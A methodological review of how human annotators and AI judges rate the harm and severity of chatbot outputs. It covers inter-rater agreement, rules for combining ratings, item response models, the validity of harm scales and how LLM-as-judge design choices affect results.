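Two other studies from 2026 asked mental health professionals to rate chatbots and got opposite results. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians per conversation. They judged five aspects of the chatbot's behavior, such as whether it noticed a risk of suicide and whether it guided the user to human care. The options were "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant". Alpha was 0.77, even though it counted close ratings as full disagreements.

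In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 responses on eight factors. They had similar training and a shared rubric, but the intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from only 0.087 to 0.295. On one factor alpha was −0.203, meaning they disagreed more than shuffled ratings would. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about ADHD.

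Agreement was highest for medical harm. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, collected 259 bad suggestions that an inexperienced doctor might make about a published case. Clinicians rated the potential harm on the World Health Organization's five-level scale, from none to death. Two clinicians rated 114 of the suggestions and agreed on 78% of them. Kappa was 0.72 unweighted and 0.88 with quadratic weights.

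Older studies mostly found less agreement. For *FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), a tool that helps developers foresee harms, seven people with experience in responsible AI rated 989 harms that developers had imagined or selected. They scored how strongly they agreed that each harm was likely and, separately, that it would be severe for the people affected. The average weighted kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

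*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) studied abuse that users direct at chatbots. Eight gender studies students rated 6,837 messages, and each message received at least three ratings. Alpha was 0.69 for whether a message was abusive and 0.46 for how severe the abuse was. *Risk-graded Safety for Handling Medical Queries in Conversational AI* (Abercrombie and Rieser, 2022) had crowdworkers grade the seriousness of medical questions from Reddit. Alpha was 0.52.

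| Study | Year | Raters per item | Scale and guidance | Agreement on harm or severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez and colleagues | 2026 | 2 clinicians | 5 levels with WHO definitions | Kappa 0.72; 0.88 with quadratic weights |
| Bentley and colleagues | 2026 | 3 clinicians | 4 categories, detailed form, training | Alpha 0.77 |
| Kim and colleagues | 2026 | 4 people with relevant experience | 5 levels for harmfulness, 3 for severity | Alpha 0.63; 0.43 to 0.56 |
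| Jafari and colleagues | 2026 | 3 psychiatrists | 5-point scales with a shared rubric | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Abercrombie and Rieser | 2022 | 3 crowdworkers | 4 grades, including "non-medical" | Alpha 0.52 |
| Cercas Curry and colleagues | 2021 | 3 or more students | 5 levels, three rounds of practice | Alpha 0.46 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2024 | 3 responsible-AI specialists | 4 degrees of agreement with a statement | Weighted kappa 0.09 |

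The coefficients differ, so small gaps in the last column are not meaningful. But the choice of coefficient alone cannot explain the gap between 0.09 and 0.88.

Expertise doesn't explain it either, since psychiatrists did worse than students. What the raters knew about each item may matter more. Lopez and colleagues' clinicians could read the full case record, including the final diagnosis. The psychiatrists read a chatbot's response to a short prompt and had to imagine the patient. Wang and colleagues' raters also had to imagine the harm.

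Large real differences between the rated items also raise an agreement coefficient, and Lopez and colleagues' suggestions ranged from harmless to fatal. Jafari and colleagues took all their responses from four modern chatbots. If most of these were of similar quality, even modest disagreement would give a low ICC. But the psychiatrists' ratings differed by as much as 1.69 points on a 5-point scale, so the disagreement wasn't always modest.

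### Disagreement between people and inconsistency within a person

Two annotators can disagree because they have different standards or because one of them was careless that day. To tell which, a team has to ask each annotator to rate the same items twice.

Cercas Curry and colleagues had annotators rate 10% of the data a second time. For the abusive/non-abusive label, kappa between a person's first and second ratings was 0.89, compared with an alpha of 0.69 between people. For severity, weighted kappa within a person was 0.79, while alpha between people was 0.42 to 0.46, depending on the chatbot. Each annotator thus had a fairly stable standard for severity, but standards differed between annotators.

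By a rough calculation, people's inconsistency with themselves accounts for about two-fifths of the disagreement between them, and lasting differences between people account for the rest. An alpha of 0.46 means that people disagreed with each other 54% as much as they would by chance, and a kappa of 0.79 means that one person's two ratings disagreed 21% as much as they would by chance. The calculation treats the two coefficients as equivalent, which they aren't quite. People may also have remembered some of their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

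The scale may have added to the disagreement. It ran from +1 for non-abusive messages to −3 for strong abuse, with 0 for "ambiguous, unclear". An annotator who was unsure about a mild insult could choose 0, while a confident one chose −1, even if both thought it equally bad. A separate "unsure" option would avoid this.

Asking the same person to rate a response again can reduce only that person's own inconsistency. Jafari and colleagues interviewed the three psychiatrists in their study and found that each had a coherent approach. One prioritized safety, another prioritized keeping the patient engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. If each had rated every response ten times, they would probably have disagreed just as much.

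### How several ratings become one label

Most users of a dataset want one label per item, so someone has to combine the ratings. The rule they choose can change the number of severe labels several-fold. In this invented example, three clinicians rate 100 recommendations as mild, moderate or severe. The last four columns show how many recommendations each rule would label severe.

| The three ratings | Number | Severe only if unanimous | Mean, rounded | Majority | Most severe rating wins |
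|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, severe, severe | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Severe, severe, moderate | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Severe, severe, mild | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Severe, moderate, moderate | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Severe, moderate, mild | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Severe, mild, mild | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| No severe rating | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **4** | **10** | **12** | **30** |

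The same ratings can give anywhere from 4 to 30 severe cases, depending on how they are combined. A senior adjudicator who settles the disputed cases could arrive at any total in this range. Taking the mean also assumes that the severity levels are equally spaced.

Real datasets show the same effect. In *ConvAbuse*, at least one annotator labeled 27% of the messages abusive, but a majority did so for only about 18%. In *DisaBench*, both annotators called 13% of the responses harmful, and at least one did so for 40%. The paper also reports a rate of 17.5% when the disputed responses are excluded, and 23.6% when they are included after a fifth person ruled on them. That person judged 57 of the 143 disputed responses harmful. They had experience in testing AI systems but no experience of disability, and according to the paper they flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose own experience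 matched the category. The three models rank in the same order with both rates, so the comparison between them is more robust than the harm rates.

The rule for combining ratings sometimes makes little difference. In Bentley and colleagues' study, the three clinicians were unanimous on 75% of 450 judgments. One of the three was always a psychologist with a doctorate, who was in the minority on only 7. Using the psychologist's rating instead of the majority's would therefore change under 2% of the labels. Using the most severe rating could change far more, since the clinicians disagreed on 114.

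Two medical studies used opposite rules for severe harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on 100 cases that doctors had referred to specialists. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. A 1 means that the action could do severe harm, and a 9 means that omitting it could. Ratings of 2 and 8 mean moderate harm, 3 and 7 mean mild harm, and 4 to 6 mean the case is uncertain. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise it drops one level. The rule is strict because severe ratings are noisy and have a large effect on the results, since a severe error weighs three times as much as a moderate one and 24 times as much as a mild one.

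Lopez and colleagues instead kept the more severe label whenever their two clinicians disagreed, which happened for 25 of the 114 suggestions with two ratings. The other 145 had only one rating, so no second rating could raise their severity. A borderline suggestion was therefore more likely to be labeled "severe" if two people rated it.

Either rule can be reasonable, because they guard against different errors. A team checking whether an AI repeats dangerous advice may prefer to overcount severe suggestions, while a team comparing AI systems may worry more that a few doubtful severe ratings will decide the ranking. Although both studies take their definitions of severity from the World Health Organization, "severe" doesn't mean the same thing in each. One doubtful physician is enough to remove the label in the first study, whereas one worried clinician is enough to apply it in the second.

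These two rules are also sensitive to the number of raters. Suppose each rater has a 30% chance of calling a borderline item severe. If the label is the most severe rating given, the item has a 30% chance of being labeled severe with one rater, 66% with three and 83% with five. If a "severe" label requires unanimity, the chance falls from 30% to 3% and then to 0.2%. A team that hired more annotators would therefore report more or less severe harm even if the content stayed the same. A majority vote is less sensitive, with chances of 30%, 22% and 16%.

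Wu and colleagues report that 95.5% of ratings on appropriate and inappropriate actions were "concordant", meaning that the three physicians were within two points of one another. This doesn't show how noisy their severe ratings are, because ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as concordant even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. If physicians agreed only that an action was appropriate, and then picked 7, 8 or 9 at random, concordance would be 100%, but all three would choose "severe" only 1 time in 27.

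### Clearer rubrics

The contrast between the two mental health studies suggests that a detailed rubric helps annotators agree. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items rather than judging overall harm directly. One item was whether the chatbot had failed to offer crisis resources when the user needed them. The most severe item they ticked for each aspect set its rating. *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on the same test, credits narrower questions and a fixed sequence of steps with helping clinicians and AI judges reach agreement of at least 0.77.

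The form probably raises agreement partly by settling disputes in advance. A psychiatrist who thinks that a list of phone numbers can drive a patient away would still have to mark its absence as potentially harmful. The added agreement doesn't show that the rubric is right. The form also inflates alpha slightly, because when a conversation contains no sign of risk, a single decision fills in "not relevant" for the other four aspects, so one agreement can count five times.

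The two studies also differed in their raters, material and coefficients, so they can't show how much of the gap is due to the form. Practice with a rubric doesn't guarantee high agreement either. Cercas Curry and colleagues revised their guidelines over three rounds of 100 messages each and discussed disagreements with their annotators, but agreement on severity stayed below 0.5.

Examples can anchor a scale, as definitions can. *PluriHarms* (2026) had people rate prompts from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather in Seattle as the example of a 0 and one about trafficking children as the example of a 100. People judged everything in between by their own values. Their ratings varied more for prompts of intermediate to high harm than for mild ones. Examples at the two ends don't define a 50, and many cut points lie around there. Examples just above and just below each cut point would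 probably anchor the scale better.

The top of a scale may need examples too. Van Doren and Ford found notable disagreement at the high end for one of their four models, Pixtral 12B, which could change how many of its responses count as extremely harmful.

### More raters per item

Averaging several people's ratings improves reliability by an amount that can be calculated. The Spearman-Brown formula, which gives the reliability of a questionnaire's total, also gives the reliability of the average of several raters, with raters taking the place of questions. If a single rater has a reliability of 0.45, about the level of *ConvAbuse*, the average of three has a reliability of (3 × 0.45) / (1 + 2 × 0.45) = 0.71.

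| Reliability of one rater | Average of three | Average of five | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 36 |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 10 |
| 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 3 |

Averaging a few raters' scores can make severity ratings reliable when people already agree moderately well, but it takes many more raters when they don't. Wang and colleagues averaged three ratings per harm, but if the reliability of one rater was 0.09, the average had a reliability of only about 0.23. Their tool helped developers think of more harms but made no significant difference to how severe those harms were. With ratings this noisy, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the tool had no effect on severity.

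Abercrombie and Rieser tested whether combining crowdworkers' labels brings them closer to an experienced nurse's. For the seriousness of medical questions, alpha with the nurse was 0.42 for individual crowdworkers and 0.58 for the combined label of three. For the riskiness of a chatbot's answers, it rose from 0.32 to 0.79. If combining labels helped only by canceling independent errors, alpha should have risen to about 0.51 for the questions and about 0.38 for the answers. The gain for the answers is far too large for that explanation, so it would be unwise to expect it elsewhere. The study also used only one nurse, and another might have graded the questions differently.

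The formula assumes that the raters come from one population and make independent errors. Jafari and colleagues argue that larger panels would not resolve their psychiatrists' disagreements. Larger panels would make the average more repeatable, since the average of 40 psychiatrists would be close to the average of another 40. But that average could be a compromise that few of them would accept, such as a middling score for a response that half consider dangerous and half consider good care. Reporting the spread of ratings alongside the average would at least make the disagreement visible.

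### Comparing items instead of rating them

When annotators share an order but not a standard of strictness, it makes sense to ask them only for the order. In best-worst scaling, an annotator sees a few items at a time, usually four, and picks the most and the least harmful. This reveals five of the six possible comparisons between the items, and leaves open only how the middle two compare. Each item's score is

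(times chosen as most harmful − times chosen as least harmful) / times shown

If a response appears in eight sets, and annotators judge it the most harmful in five and the least harmful in one, its score is (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5.

The method avoids two problems that *You are an expert annotator* (2024) describes: people prefer different parts of a rating scale, and one person's use of a scale can shift as they see more examples. It also makes disagreement useful, because two comments rightly get similar scores when annotators are split over which is worse. For this reason *Ruddit* (2021), which used best-worst scaling to score the offensiveness of Reddit comments, measures split-half reliability instead of the usual agreement coefficients. Split-half reliability is the correlation between two sets of scores, each computed from a random half of the annotations.

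*Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) compared the two methods on how positive or negative words and phrases sound. With equal numbers of annotations, split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for a rating scale. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many annotations. However, this task was easier than rating harm. A split-half reliability of 0.95 with ten ratings per item in each half implies a reliability of roughly 0.66 for a single rating, which is higher than in most of the harm studies above. For harm, best-worst scaling could reduce the number of annotations needed by more than this if the main problem is that annotators differ in strictness, or by less if they disagree about which items are more harmful.

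Best-worst scaling produces purely relative scores, which is a bigger limitation for harm than for sentiment. Annotators have to pick a "most harmful" response even when all four are harmless, so a high score doesn't show that a response is harmful. And if 2% of responses are severe, 92% of randomly chosen sets of four contain no severe response, and annotators would spend nearly all their time comparing harmless items. A team would need to select likely harmful responses first. It could then rank them by comparison and have the people responsible for the policy read down the list and decide where to start blocking. They may still disagree about where, but they would set one cutoff for everyone instead of leaving each annotator to apply their own.

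## Whether the levels measure harm

A shared cutoff makes decisions more consistent, but the decisions may still be wrong in the same way. Suppose all of a team's annotators rate responses by how hostile they sound. The annotators could agree on every item, with kappa, alpha and AC2 all equal to 1, and still rate a polite guide to finding an ex-partner "negligible".

Reliability limits how valid ratings can be, but reliable ratings aren't necessarily valid. In classical test theory, ratings with a reliability of R can't correlate with true severity at more than √R, so an annotator with a reliability of 0.45 can reach a correlation of 0.67 at most. For the annotators who agree perfectly about hostility, the maximum is 1, but the actual correlation could be close to 0.

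### Evidence of validity when nobody observes the harm

A scale has content validity if its rubric covers the harms its users care about and leaves out everything else. People can check this by reading the instructions. In *PluriHarms*, raters imagined that an AI gave a helpful and accurate answer, then judged how much harm a user could do by misusing it. This covers misuse, such as a stalker using good directions, but omits harm from wrong answers, such as a patient getting the wrong dose. The omission doesn't matter if a platform uses the ratings to filter dangerous requests, but it would be serious if a hospital used them to vet a medical chatbot.

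Ratings have convergent validity if they correlate with other measures of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they correlate less with measures of something else, such as rudeness. They have criterion validity if they predict an outcome that matters in its own right. The political forecasters in the Good Judgment Project had such a criterion, because their forecasts could be checked against whether each event happened.

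Harm ratings can almost never be checked against what happened afterwards. A chatbot company seldom learns what a user did after reading a response, and if it blocks the response, nobody finds out what the user would have done with it. Serious outcomes are also rare. Suppose one "high" response in 10,000 leads to an injury, compared with one "low" response in 100,000. A study that followed up 10,000 of each would expect one injury from the "high" responses and 0.1 from the "low" ones, and it would have a 37% chance of finding no injuries from the "high" ones.

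Researchers check harm ratings against other ratings, usually from experts. Agreement between them is only convergent evidence of validity, even when a paper calls the experts' labels the ground truth. If experts and annotators make the same mistakes, the comparison won't reveal them.

### A model with severity, cut points and strictness

Statistical models can't supply the missing outcomes, but they can show whether a set of ratings behaves like a measurement of one underlying quantity. Item response models come from educational testing, where they separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. For harm ratings, they separate the severity of a response from the strictness of the annotator. A simple version for one question is

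ln(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ + s − c_k

Here p_k is the probability that the annotator chooses level *k*, θ is the severity of the response, *s* is the annotator's strictness, and c_k is the cut point between level *k* − 1 and level *k*. An annotator of average strictness (*s* = 0) is equally likely to choose either level when θ = c_k. Severity is latent (nobody observes it), so software has to infer it from the ratings.

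Suppose a scale has cut points at −2 (between negligible and low), 0 (low and medium) and 2 (medium and high), and the ex-partner response has a severity of 0.5. For an average annotator, "low" is e^2.5 = 12.2 times as likely as "negligible", "medium" is e^0.5 = 1.65 times as likely as "low", and "high" is e^−1.5 = 0.22 times as likely as "medium". Making the four probabilities add up to 1 gives the middle row of this table:

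| Annotator | Negligible | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (*s* = −1) | 12% | 53% | 32% | 3% |
| Average (*s* = 0) | 3% | 32% | 53% | 12% |
| Strict (*s* = 1) | under 1% | 12% | 54% | 33% |

The strict annotator is about 12 times as likely as the lenient one to call this response "high", although both see the same severity. In practice, the software starts from the actual ratings and finds the severities, strictnesses and cut points that make them most probable. A "high" from a lenient annotator therefore counts as stronger evidence of severity than one from a strict annotator.

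The resulting severities are often described as an interval scale because a one-unit increase anywhere on the scale multiplies the odds of choosing the higher of two neighboring levels by e, or about 2.7. This describes how people choose levels. It doesn't show that the step from 1 to 2 adds as much harm in the world as the step from 4 to 5, so anyone who reads averages of these scores as amounts of harm is still assuming that it does.

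### Levels that mark no range of their own

The estimated cut points also show whether each level is ever the most likely rating. Suppose the cut point between low and medium were 1 and the one between medium and high were 0, which is the wrong order. At a severity of 0.5, an average annotator would be equally likely to choose "low" and "high", and only 61% as likely to choose "medium" as "low". As severity rose, the most likely rating would jump from "low" to "high" without ever being "medium". This might happen if the rubric defined "medium" too narrowly.

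In *Collapsing Scale Categories*, Colvin and Gorgun (2020) found this pattern in a well-known self-esteem questionnaire. They randomly assigned 991 people to versions with four, six or eight levels and checked the results against guidelines by the psychometrician John Linacre. Two of these guidelines are that every level should be the most probable one somewhere on the scale, and that neighboring cut points should be 1.4 to 5 units apart.

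The six-level version failed both tests. Its cut points were at −0.64, −0.41, 0.02, −0.03 and 1.06, so the third and fourth were out of order, and the fourth level was never the most probable answer even though people chose it 14% of the time. The levels were also very unevenly spaced. The second was 0.23 units wide and the fifth was 1.09, so numbering the levels 1 to 6 misrepresents the distances between them. In the eight-level version, three levels were never the most probable answer.

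A level can fail this test and still carry information. In both long versions, people who chose a higher level had higher average positions on the underlying scale, even at the levels that were never the most probable. The middle levels also had no labels, so respondents had to guess the difference between a 3 and a 4. A harm scale that defines each level in writing might do better, but a team would have to check.

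Merging neighboring levels until four remained made the levels distinct and slightly strengthened their correlations with a second self-esteem questionnaire. The version that had four levels from the start had the strongest correlations. This suggests that a team with too many levels should give its annotators a shorter scale rather than just merge levels afterwards, though here too the criterion was another set of self-ratings.

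### A scale for hate speech

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) applied these models to hate speech in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. They wanted one continuous score that runs from calls for genocide, through violence, dehumanization, hostility and bias, to neutral speech, then counterspeech and support for the group being discussed. They asked people ten narrower questions with ordered answers, on topics such as insult, respect and violence, instead of asking them to place comments directly on that range.

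In 2019, 11,143 American crowdworkers rated 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Each worker rated six comments from a common reference set and 20 others, and each of those others went to four workers in overlapping batches. The overlap let the software tell a strict worker from a worker with an unusually hateful batch. The model is

ln(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

where θ is the comment's hate speech score, δ is the difficulty of the question, α describes the rater, and τ_k is the cut point. Difficulty matters because a comment has to be more extreme to get a high answer on the question about genocide than on the one about insults. The sign of α follows the convention for exams, in which a severe examiner gives lower marks. A high α here therefore belongs to a worker who is slow to call things hateful.

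The scores had a reliability of 0.94, which Kennedy and colleagues translate into five or six distinguishable levels. The usual formula takes the ratio of real spread to error, G = √(0.94/0.06) = 3.96, and gives (4G + 1)/3 = 5.6 levels. The number of levels depends on the sample, which contained far more hateful and supportive comments than ordinary traffic. If a platform's comments were half as spread out and the error were the same, the reliability would be 0.80 and three levels would be distinguishable.

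The estimates of the workers' strictness also had a reliability of 0.94, so most of the measured differences between workers were real. Kennedy and colleagues conclude that raters don't have to agree as long as each applies their own standard consistently, since two people with different standards should give different answers. On this view, a low kappa is no reason to discard ratings from annotators who agree on the ranking but differ in strictness, like those in *DisaBench*.

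The correction assumes that a worker is equally strict about everything, so it can't fix the ratings of someone who is lenient only about insults to one group. It also measures strictness relative to other workers, so if nearly all of them miss a coded slur, the comment gets a low score and the few who recognize the slur look strict.

The scale's content is based on academic work, American hate crime law and platforms' own policies. The evidence that its scores agree with related measures is mixed. They correlated at 0.66 with a toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, but only at 0.42 with Jigsaw's classifier for attacks on identity, which sound closer to hate speech. The lower figure might be partly because an ordinary correlation is poorly suited to comparing two differently shaped scales. Correlations among the ten questions ranged from 0.31 to 0.93, and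 0.31 is low for two questions meant to measure the same thing. There was no criterion outside the ratings to check the scores against.

### Whether each step up the scale means more harm

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI*, tried to measure how well people's scores follow severity while assuming less about how people use a scale. Each item in their data pairs a prompt with an image that an AI model generated from it. Crowdworkers from 30 demographic groups, each a combination of age, gender and ethnicity, scored the harm of each pair from 0 to 4. Five experts also labeled each pair safe or unsafe using detailed guidelines. True severity can't be observed, so the study uses an expert's "unsafe" label as a proxy for severity above some threshold.

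The first of two metrics, the monotonic precision area, reflects whether each higher score means a higher chance that an expert said "unsafe". For every score, it takes the share of "unsafe" labels among the items with that score. It then compares that share with each lower score in turn, subtracting the highest share found up to that lower score, and adds up the differences. Dividing the total by 6, the maximum for a scale from 0 to 4, gives a result between 0 and 1 (negative totals count as 0). Here are three invented groups:

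| Group | Unsafe at 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 0.83 |
| Flat middle | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Single jump | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The metric rightly gives a lower value to the flat middle. But it gives its highest value to the single jump, where 2, 3 and 4 all mean the same thing and two levels would have worked as well. A low value is therefore more informative than a high one.

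The second metric, the weighted recall area, is the chance that a random unsafe item scores higher than a random safe one. It is the sum, over all scores, of the share of unsafe items at that score times the share of safe items below it. It is like the AUC except that ties count as failures, so a rater who chose among the five scores at random with equal probability would get 0.4 instead of the AUC's 0.5.

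The 30 groups were about equally good at telling safe from unsafe (0.49 to 0.58 on the second metric), but differed more in whether a 3 meant something worse than a 2 (0.12 to 0.35 on the first). Mishra and colleagues report that Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest values on the first metric. That is true on average, but two of the six East Asian groups had the sixth and seventh highest values of the 30. Averages on this metric range from 0.20 for Latinx groups to 0.26 for White groups, and from 0.21 for Generation Z to 0.24 for Generation X. Men and women both average 0.23.

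The kind of content mattered more. For the crowd as a whole, the first metric was 0.46 for sexual content, 0.32 for violent content and 0.22 for bias. No group had the lowest result for every kind of content. When the two metrics are combined, Latinx raters had the lowest result of the five ethnic groups for sexual content, the second highest for violence and the highest for bias. Members of a group agreed with one another barely more than they agreed with outsiders, so a person's age, gender or ethnicity is a poor predictor of how they use the scale.

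A low value may reflect poor use of the scale or a different view of harm. The reference is a group of experts who apply one set of guidelines. If the guidelines omit a harm that one group of raters notices, noticing it lowers that group's value. Mishra and colleagues suggest recruiting more raters from groups with high values. With experts as the reference, this could mean recruiting people who agree with the experts for a dataset meant to capture diverse views. They also describe comparing each group with the rest of the crowd instead, but that would also penalize minority views.

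### Predicting one person's ratings

*PluriHarms* deliberately looked for disagreement. It started with 5,692 risky prompts and used a language model to write 11 variants of each, with intended harm levels from 0.0 (completely benign) to 1.0 (unambiguously harmful). From these 62,612 prompts, an algorithm selected 150 that covered many topics. It favored the middle of the range, so 64% had an intended level of 0.4 to 0.6 and only 2% were at the two extremes. One hundred Americans then rated all 150 from 0 to 100. Their ratings correlated with the intended levels at 0.59.

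In *PluriHarms*, harm ratings tended to be higher among people who had experienced more toxicity online or used social media more often, and lower among men, liberals and people with more education. These traits and a set of psychological measures explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved children or self-harm, explained 27%. The paper fairly describes the effect of traits as small but systematic. Because the effect is small, a team can't represent people's views of harm just by balancing its annotators on demographics.

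A person's own past ratings are much more useful. The researchers gave models 100 prompts with ratings and had them predict each person's ratings of the other 50:

| Model | Average error with the group's mean ratings | Average error with the person's own ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, shown the ratings | 25 points | 20 points |
| GPT-4.1, given a written profile of values | 26 points | 23 points |
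| SafetyAnalyst, a specialized safety model | 36 points | 31 points |

Personal ratings cut GPT-4.1's error by 23% and SafetyAnalyst's by 14%. Another safety model, WildGuard, had an error of 36 points when the researchers used its probability of harm and 40 when they used its yes-or-no label, compared with 39 for random guessing. The test converts a yes-or-no label to 0 or 100, which is a poor guess for the borderline prompts that make up most of the test. The comparison is somewhat unfair to WildGuard because it estimates the probability of harm, while the raters judged how much harm could result.

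The gains from personal ratings could come from a person's values or from their strictness. If someone rates everything 15 points below average, a model can learn that from 100 examples without learning what they consider harmful. The written profiles, which describe values, produced less than half the gain that the ratings did, so strictness may account for part of the difference. Testing a model that only shifted the predictions for each person up or down by a constant would show how much strictness contributes.

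### When two levels are both reasonable

An annotator may think that the ex-partner response could reasonably be "medium" or "high", depending on how they read the rubric or what they assume about the user. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. Most annotation tasks hide it by making annotators choose one level, and the discussion so far has left it out.

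This can mislead a team that wants to know whether an AI judge can replace its annotators. Suppose a team has many annotators rate one response "harmful" or "safe", and runs two judges on it many times. The numbers are invented:

| | Only "harmful" is reasonable | Only "safe" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choose "harmful" when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
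| Judge X | 10% | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Judge Y | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Annotators who find both labels reasonable split evenly when they have to choose one, while Judge X always picks "harmful". Comparing forced choices therefore makes Judge Y look perfect and Judge X far too strict, even though Judge X's judgments of which labels are reasonable match the annotators' exactly. A platform that wants to block anything at least half of its annotators could reasonably consider harmful should block this response, because 70% of them could. Using Judge X would lead to that decision, but using Judge Y would not.

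The team can't discover this from the forced choices, because infinitely many combinations of views produce the same 40%. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the views can be recovered only if the task has an option for every combination of labels that a rater might find reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, adding a clearly defined "maybe" is enough. Four levels allow 15 combinations, but if raters hesitate only between adjacent levels, seven options are enough, one for each level and one for each adjacent pair.

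The researchers tested the argument on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, with nine commercial models as judges. Judges chosen using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by a method that takes all reasonable ratings into account. In an earlier version of the study with eight models, the best judge of toxicity ranked second to last when they used forced choices.

The 31% is a worst case and rests partly on simulation. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed how often someone who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They took the range of assumptions from the AI judges, whose answers they could collect in both formats. If people would accept both labels less often than assumed, forced choices are less of a problem. In the experiments, comparing the full distribution of people's choices with the judge's worked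 nearly as well as the better method until about 20% to 30% of those who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one.

Collecting the missing data might not be expensive. In the experiments, 100 simulated pairs of human ratings, one in each format, worked almost as well as complete data. Nobody seems to have collected such pairs from real annotators for a four-level harm scale, where annotators probably often hesitate between neighboring levels.

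### Disagreement as error and as information

Many teams treat disagreement as error, and some of it clearly is. People misread items and click the wrong button, and *PluriHarms* excluded 8 of its 108 participants for failing attention checks. Treating disagreement as error also makes sense when the question is whether a response breaks a written policy, because whoever wrote the policy can say what the right answer is. An annotator who disagrees with the policy should still apply it, and if many annotators get it wrong, the rubric needs revising.

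The opposing view, which language researchers call perspectivism, is that disagreement shows how differently people experience the same content, and that averaging the ratings loses this information. The success of personalized prediction partly supports this view, because careless mistakes are unpredictable. If a model can predict how someone's ratings of new prompts will differ from the average, those differences aren't just carelessness.

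But predictable disagreement isn't always informative about harm. A strict annotator predictably gives high ratings, which is a reason to adjust them. An annotator who never finds insults to immigrants harmful is also predictable, but few platforms would want their labels to reflect that view. The disagreement most worth keeping is between people who understand the question and would give the same answer again, but differ on which items are worse. Most datasets can't isolate this disagreement because they contain only one rating per person per item and don't record which other ratings the person would have accepted.

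Even with a better dataset, someone would have to choose whose judgment should count. Mishra and colleagues show an image that an AI model generated for the prompt "A person with schizophrenia". Latinx men from Generation Z rated it 1 out of 4 for harm and Latinx women of the same generation rated it 4, so a mean of 2.5 would describe neither group. People with schizophrenia may be best placed to judge whether the image is harmful, but the study grouped its raters only by age, gender and ethnicity.

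## How stable and accurate the ratings of AI judges are

AI judges cost much less than panels of annotators, so many teams have an AI judge rate everything and use people only to check its ratings. Teams usually do this by comparing the judge's ratings with the average human rating, and so treat that average as the right standard. The result also depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and the scale, which teams often choose without testing.

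### Ten models, three prompts and four scales

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied the model, the prompt and the rating scale. They gave three prompts to each of ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The shortest prompt was a bare instruction, and the longest described the points on the scale and added worked examples. Each prompt had four versions, which asked for a whole number from 1 to 7, −3 to 3 or 0 to 100, or a decimal from 0 to 1. The resulting 120 judges each rated 521 short sentences for toxicity and 501 for sentiment. Fifteen people had rated each toxicity sentence from 1 to 7, with an alpha of 0.68, and ten had rated each sentiment sentence, with an alpha of 0.86.

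The researchers converted every score to the 1–7 scale and compared it with the mean human rating. Bias is how far a judge's average score is above or below the human average. Per-item error is the average gap between a judge's score and the mean human rating for the same sentence, ignoring direction.

| Scale | Toxicity: bias | Toxicity: per-item error | Sentiment: bias | Sentiment: per-item error |
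|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

These are good results. For toxicity, alpha between a judge and the people's mean averaged 0.91 to 0.94, depending on the prompt. If one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.68, they should correlate with the mean of 15 others at about 0.81, so a typical judge was closer to the panel than a typical member would be, though the comparison is rough because alpha isn't a correlation. But rating how offensive a sentence sounds is easier than rating how much damage a chatbot's advice could do. The study also left out the most toxic sentences to protect its annotators, so it doesn't test the top of the scale.

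Over both tasks, the two finer scales had less bias on average than the two coarser ones (0.08 points against 0.15) and less per-item error (0.44 against 0.55). These differences have simpler explanations, so they aren't good evidence that AI judges can make finer distinctions than a seven-level scale allows.

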